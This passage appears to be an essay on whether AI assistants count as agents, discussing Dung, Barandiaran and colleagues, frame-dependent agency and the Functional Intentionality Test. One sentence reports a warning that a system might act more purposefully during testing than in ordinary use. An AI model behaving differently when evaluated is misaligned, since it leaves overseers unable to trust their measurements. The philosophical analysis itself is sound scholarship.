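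Some definitions avoid the issue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have mental states like a human's, and point out that a robot can find its way around a room and do complex work there without human-like beliefs about the room. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, uses words such as "want" in "a purely behaviourist sense" because they help predict what AI systems will do. A sceptic can fairly answer that such definitions change the meaning of "agent" without showing that assistants are agents in the philosopher's sense, though the changed meaning may be all that somebody writing a safety rule needs.

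### Acting for reasons

Having beliefs and desires might not be enough, since a reason also has to be the agent's own. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* discusses the philosopher Patrick Butlin's argument that some fairly ordinary AI systems already act for reasons. These systems learn by trial and error and build a model of their environment that predicts what will follow from each action. They choose actions by combining these predictions with the value of each outcome. In Butlin's words, they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

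Dung agrees that these systems have an important ability, but calls it goal-directed control and contrasts it with habit. An animal acting from habit has learned that an action tends to work out well, but doesn't represent the outcome that makes it worthwhile. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the outcome less desirable. In a 1981 study by Adams and Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and made them ill to give them an aversion to the pellets. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, even though it no longer released pellets that could remind them of the aversion.

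An evaluator could do the same with an assistant. Suppose the assistant has learned to book one airline because its principal likes the airline's airport lounge, and the principal then mentions that the lounge has closed. An assistant with goal-directed control should reconsider the airline for the next trip, while one that acts from habit will keep booking it until someone complains.

In Dung's view, passing this kind of test still doesn't make the reasons the system's own. The brain also calculates how to move a person's fingers around a cup, and the person can neither reflect on those calculations nor consciously experience them, so they are not the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for its own reasons if it has two things:

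- **Beliefs in a fairly demanding sense.** The system's information has to be separate enough from its motives to combine with different ones. It also needs some internal structure, and has to change in the light of new evidence. An assistant that learns that a museum closes on Mondays should be able to use the fact both for a principal who wants to visit the museum and for one who wants to avoid the crowds around it.
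- **The ability to reflect on its reasons.** The system has to recognise them as reasons, and to keep or revise them as a result.

Dung offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in other ways. An advantage of the proposal is that researchers can look for both abilities. Current assistants probably come closer to the first. They can report reasons fluently, but the experiments on introspection give little assurance that these reports describe what caused the behaviour. Reflection that changes nothing would also not help make the reasons their own.

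### Borrowed goals

It is roughly true that an assistant has only other people's goals. Chai and Railton note that humans still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, and that the agents are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Popa adds that even when an AI system appears to set its own goals, they are steps towards a goal that came with its design. For example, an assistant might decide to find a hotel near a conference, but only because somebody wants to attend.

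An assistant that takes its goals from someone else may still be an agent. A lawyer may spend a year trying to win a house for a client without caring who lives in it. The lawyer has taken on the client's end but is still clearly an agent, in both the legal and the philosophical sense. Bent allows an agent's objectives to be "externally specified or internally generated", and Chai and Railton say that taking goals from outside is not essential to agency, since people and animals also form and change their end goals. Taking goals from outside can still be compatible with agency, as the lawyer's case shows.

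The sceptic will reply that the lawyer can refuse the case or resign, whereas no one asks an assistant whether it wants the job. The lawyer took on the client's goal for their own reasons, such as earning a living, and could drop it for other reasons. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* suggests defining an agent as something that things can be "up to", and whether to take the case is up to the lawyer.

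A conscript can't resign but still acts when digging a trench, so agency can't depend on being able to resign. The conscript does have a life apart from the order, including a wish to be at home. The sceptic should therefore say that an agent needs some aims that don't come from whoever instructs it, even if it never gets to act on them.

Assistants may meet that condition. Many will refuse to forge a receipt, whoever asks. Refusing isn't the principal's goal, since it frustrates the principal, and the assistant refuses other principals too. The sceptic can say that the goal is the developer's, but then the argument depends entirely on where a goal came from.

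Popa defends such a distinction. An animal's goals, such as survival, come from nature and its surroundings, while designers choose an AI system's goals for their own purposes. Popa's example is an app that monitors its user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The overestimate only makes sense because the designers want to encourage people to seek help, so someone who examines only the software will miss the explanation.

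This account is good for finding where to look when the app goes wrong, but it gives strange results as a test of ownership. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, and raise her to love farming. If at forty she loves the work, has compared it with other lives and would defend it against her parents, the goal is hers, even though they chose it before she was born. Ownership seems to depend on the part the goal now plays in her thinking, which brings us back to conditions like Dung's.

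The assistant's position differs from hers in that the vendor can change the assistant's aims overnight with a new version of the model, and the assistant has no say. That makes it a very dependent agent and a poor candidate for blame. Popa reaches much the same conclusion, accepting that AI systems have a sense of agency but not moral agency, and tracing responsibility to the people who design and deploy them.

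A principal has little reason to regret that an assistant's goals depend on their own. Wilson and colleagues observe that an action on another's behalf is "not fully autonomous, as it conforms to the other's mental states". Someone who delegates a trip to Lisbon wants that conformity, and would find it harder to trust an assistant that strongly preferred Porto.

### Whether agency needs consciousness

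*AI Narrative Breakdown* requires "a moment of conscious decision", which would exclude assistants whatever their goals were, if they have no experiences. The requirement has some merit, because a reason for doing something is usually a reason *for someone*, and it is hard to see how a missed flight could matter to a system without experiences. Calculations that steer our hands without our awareness don't seem to be our reasons, and perhaps all of an assistant's calculations are like that.

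But people also do many things without consciously deciding to. A driver on a familiar road changes gear, slows for a junction and arrives home with no memory of deciding to do any of it, yet these are all actions. Defenders of the requirement can answer that the driver is conscious and would notice if something went wrong. This may be true, but it replaces the requirement of a conscious decision with the claim that only conscious beings can be agents, which is what the sceptic had to show.

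Ranisch and Salloch treat the question as open in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026). Dung keeps consciousness out of the definition of agency because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, so including it would make every judgement about agency equally contestable, and because "agency" can explain differences between systems that "consciousness" does not. Dung accepts that this assumption is controversial and that some forms of agency may turn out to require experience.

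These are good reasons to leave consciousness out of an operational definition, since evaluators have no agreed test for it, but they aren't evidence that consciousness doesn't matter. Someone who thinks it does matter should say that the definition covers systems that behave like agents, and reserve the word "agent" for those that are also conscious.

### The biological account

Other philosophers and scientists define agency by conditions other than mental states. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, relied on undefined notions such as sensing and acting. They set three conditions of their own.

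The first is individuality. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an organism's identity is its own, whereas an artefact's is given to it by people. They also argue that an agent can't depend on an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, because the observer is an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end.

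The definition also requires an agent to be the source of its activity, a condition called interactional asymmetry. A gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind, but it still acts because it uses slight movements of its wings to go where it wants. Who supplies the energy is therefore a poor measure of this condition. Finally, an agent must regulate what it does by norms, so that its activity can go well or badly by a standard.

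Even a very simple cell-like system can meet all of these conditions. It keeps itself in existence by controlling what crosses its membrane, and it falls apart if it does this badly. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as an organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They don't restrict this definition to living things. Barandiaran (2025) still defends the approach in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, and extends it from protocells to human beings.

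An assistant meets this account's criteria poorly. Its vendor decides which programs and files belong to it. Outside events usually activate it, although it can set timers. Most importantly, nothing it does for its principal keeps it running. If it books the wrong hotel, the server keeps running, and the booking is a mistake only by the principal's standard.

An engineer could bring an assistant closer to meeting this account by having it earn a small commission on every booking, pay for its own computing from the proceeds, and shut down when the money ran out. Booking well would then help to sustain the assistant, and it would have its own standard by which things could go badly. But it would also have a reason to recommend the hotel that pays the highest commission, which is the kind of conflict of interest that an agent's duty of loyalty is supposed to prevent. This account is therefore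 a bad specification for an assistant, even though it is a good theory of organisms.

### Where an assistant ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take over these conditions, but separate having goals from adapting to pursue them, which makes four. They argue that none of the four has an answer until somebody has chosen a frame of reference:

- **A boundary.** Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program could likewise include a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
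- **A set of causes.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall is hardly the source of the action. But whether a causal analysis finds an agent depends on which variables the analyst put into it.
- **A standard for meaningful goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing just that.
- **A standard for adaptation.** A program that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change in its rules counts.

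Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames give much better predictions than others.

Abel and colleagues' argument only partly answers Barandiaran and colleagues. An observer can draw many boundaries around a cell, but the cell's membrane holds it together whether or not anyone draws one. Abel and colleagues have shown that *measuring* agency requires choosing a boundary, and Barandiaran and colleagues could accept that while denying that all boundaries are equal. The reply is convincing for assistants, however, because an assistant has no membrane and there are at least three places where its boundary could reasonably be drawn.

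| What is inside | What the system does | Where its goals come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Turns text into more text | Its training and each prompt |
| The model and its harness | Calls tools, keeps notes, wakes for timers | Its training and a mandate in its own files |
| The model, its harness and the principal | Travels to Lisbon and gives a talk | Mostly the principal, who is now part of it |

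Whether an assistant's goals come from outside therefore depends on where the assistant's boundary is drawn. If the assistant is only the model, its mandate comes from outside every time, but if it includes the harness, the mandate is already inside, in a database. Being stored there can't be enough to make the goal the assistant's own, just as putting a client's instructions in a lawyer's briefcase doesn't make them the lawyer's wishes. For the same reason, a sceptic's argument is weak if it relies on the goal being "external", and would be better based on the role the goal plays.

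Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that theories of action built on intention can't establish that systems made up of people and machines are autonomous agents, but that the approach of Barandiaran and colleagues can. Under the widest boundary, their account might therefore count the assistant and its principal together as an autonomous agent, even though it excludes the assistant alone.

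Treating a person and their assistant as a single agent is useless for deciding whether the assistant served them well, because acting on someone's behalf takes two parties. If the research leader and her secretary agent were a single agent, she would have declined the neighbouring laboratory's twelve invitations herself, and there would be no agency loss to measure. An evaluator assessing loyalty therefore has to treat the principal as separate from the agent, and will usually want to count the harness as part of the agent, because the permissions and the memory are there. The single-agent view may still be a sensible way to describe someone who has relied on an assistant for years.

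### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, turn the features that philosophers and courts associate with intention into a score. They take their lead from the law, which cannot look inside a defendant's head. As Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, the project's web page, explains, courts infer intent from conduct, patterns and context. The test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

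| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps robust goals across contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Reliably compares many possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Directs itself across contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks at once | Persists despite heavy or hostile interference |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Reasons consistently across contexts |

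The evaluator tests the system with planning problems, jobs that need several tools, and deliberate disturbances, and needs no access to the model's internals. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores for purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. An average below 1 gives level 0, from 1 up to 2 gives level 1, from 2 up to 3 gives level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 gives level 3, and anything higher gives level 4. For example, a hypothetical travel assistant with scores of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2 would average 2.6 and be at level 2.

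Higher levels are meant to bring closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers should keep most systems at a level suited to their use, for instance by limiting memory to reduce temporal commitment or limiting planning depth to reduce foresight. Reducing foresight shows a problem with averaging the scores. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 1 because it predicts only trivial consequences, averages 3.4 and is placed at level 3. The same system with full foresight would average 4 and be placed at level 4. The first system would therefore get less supervision, even though it is worse at predicting the consequences of its actions. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend extra limits on persistent, self-starting systems with poor foresight, but an evaluator would have to read the separate scores to identify those systems.

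The paper reports no results yet. Its only worked example is an imaginary system that drafts commercial contracts, scored at about 3.0. The paper leaves the reliability of human scoring to later studies and warns that a system might act more purposefully during the test than in use.

Norm Ai, a company that builds legal AI, reports a separate set of expert ratings in its post *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*. Experts rated legally relevant behaviour, such as autonomy and keeping to a goal, and gave Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, an average of 7.39 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, an average of 9.48. The legal scholar Daniel Gervais worked on the research. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can give weight to artificial agency without treating AI systems as persons or as conscious. If so, a court could use such ratings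 even if the sceptic were right.

The Functional Intentionality Test could show a sceptic that an assistant's behaviour is structured like intentional action and keeps that structure when somebody interferes with it. An interpretationist would count that as good evidence of real intentions. The test can't persuade someone who thinks that intentions need consciousness or a living body. Chiappetta and Mahari don't intend it to, since they explicitly make no claim that AI systems are conscious or morally responsible.

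The test reveals almost nothing about whether an assistant's goals are borrowed. Its volition dimension measures whether a system starts subtasks without a prompt, and an assistant told to take care of someone's travel can start dozens of them in pursuit of a goal that belongs entirely to its principal. The purpose score is an even worse fit, because it is higher for a system that holds on to an objective and lower for one that adopts whichever goal it heard last. If the principal calls off a trip to Lisbon, a good assistant drops the goal at once, and a careless evaluator could take points off for it. To find out whose goal it was, an evaluator would have to send the cancellation twice, once from the principal and once from a stranger, and give full marks only if the assistant obeyed the first and ignored the second. The sceptic would call this obedience, which would probably satisfy the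 principal.
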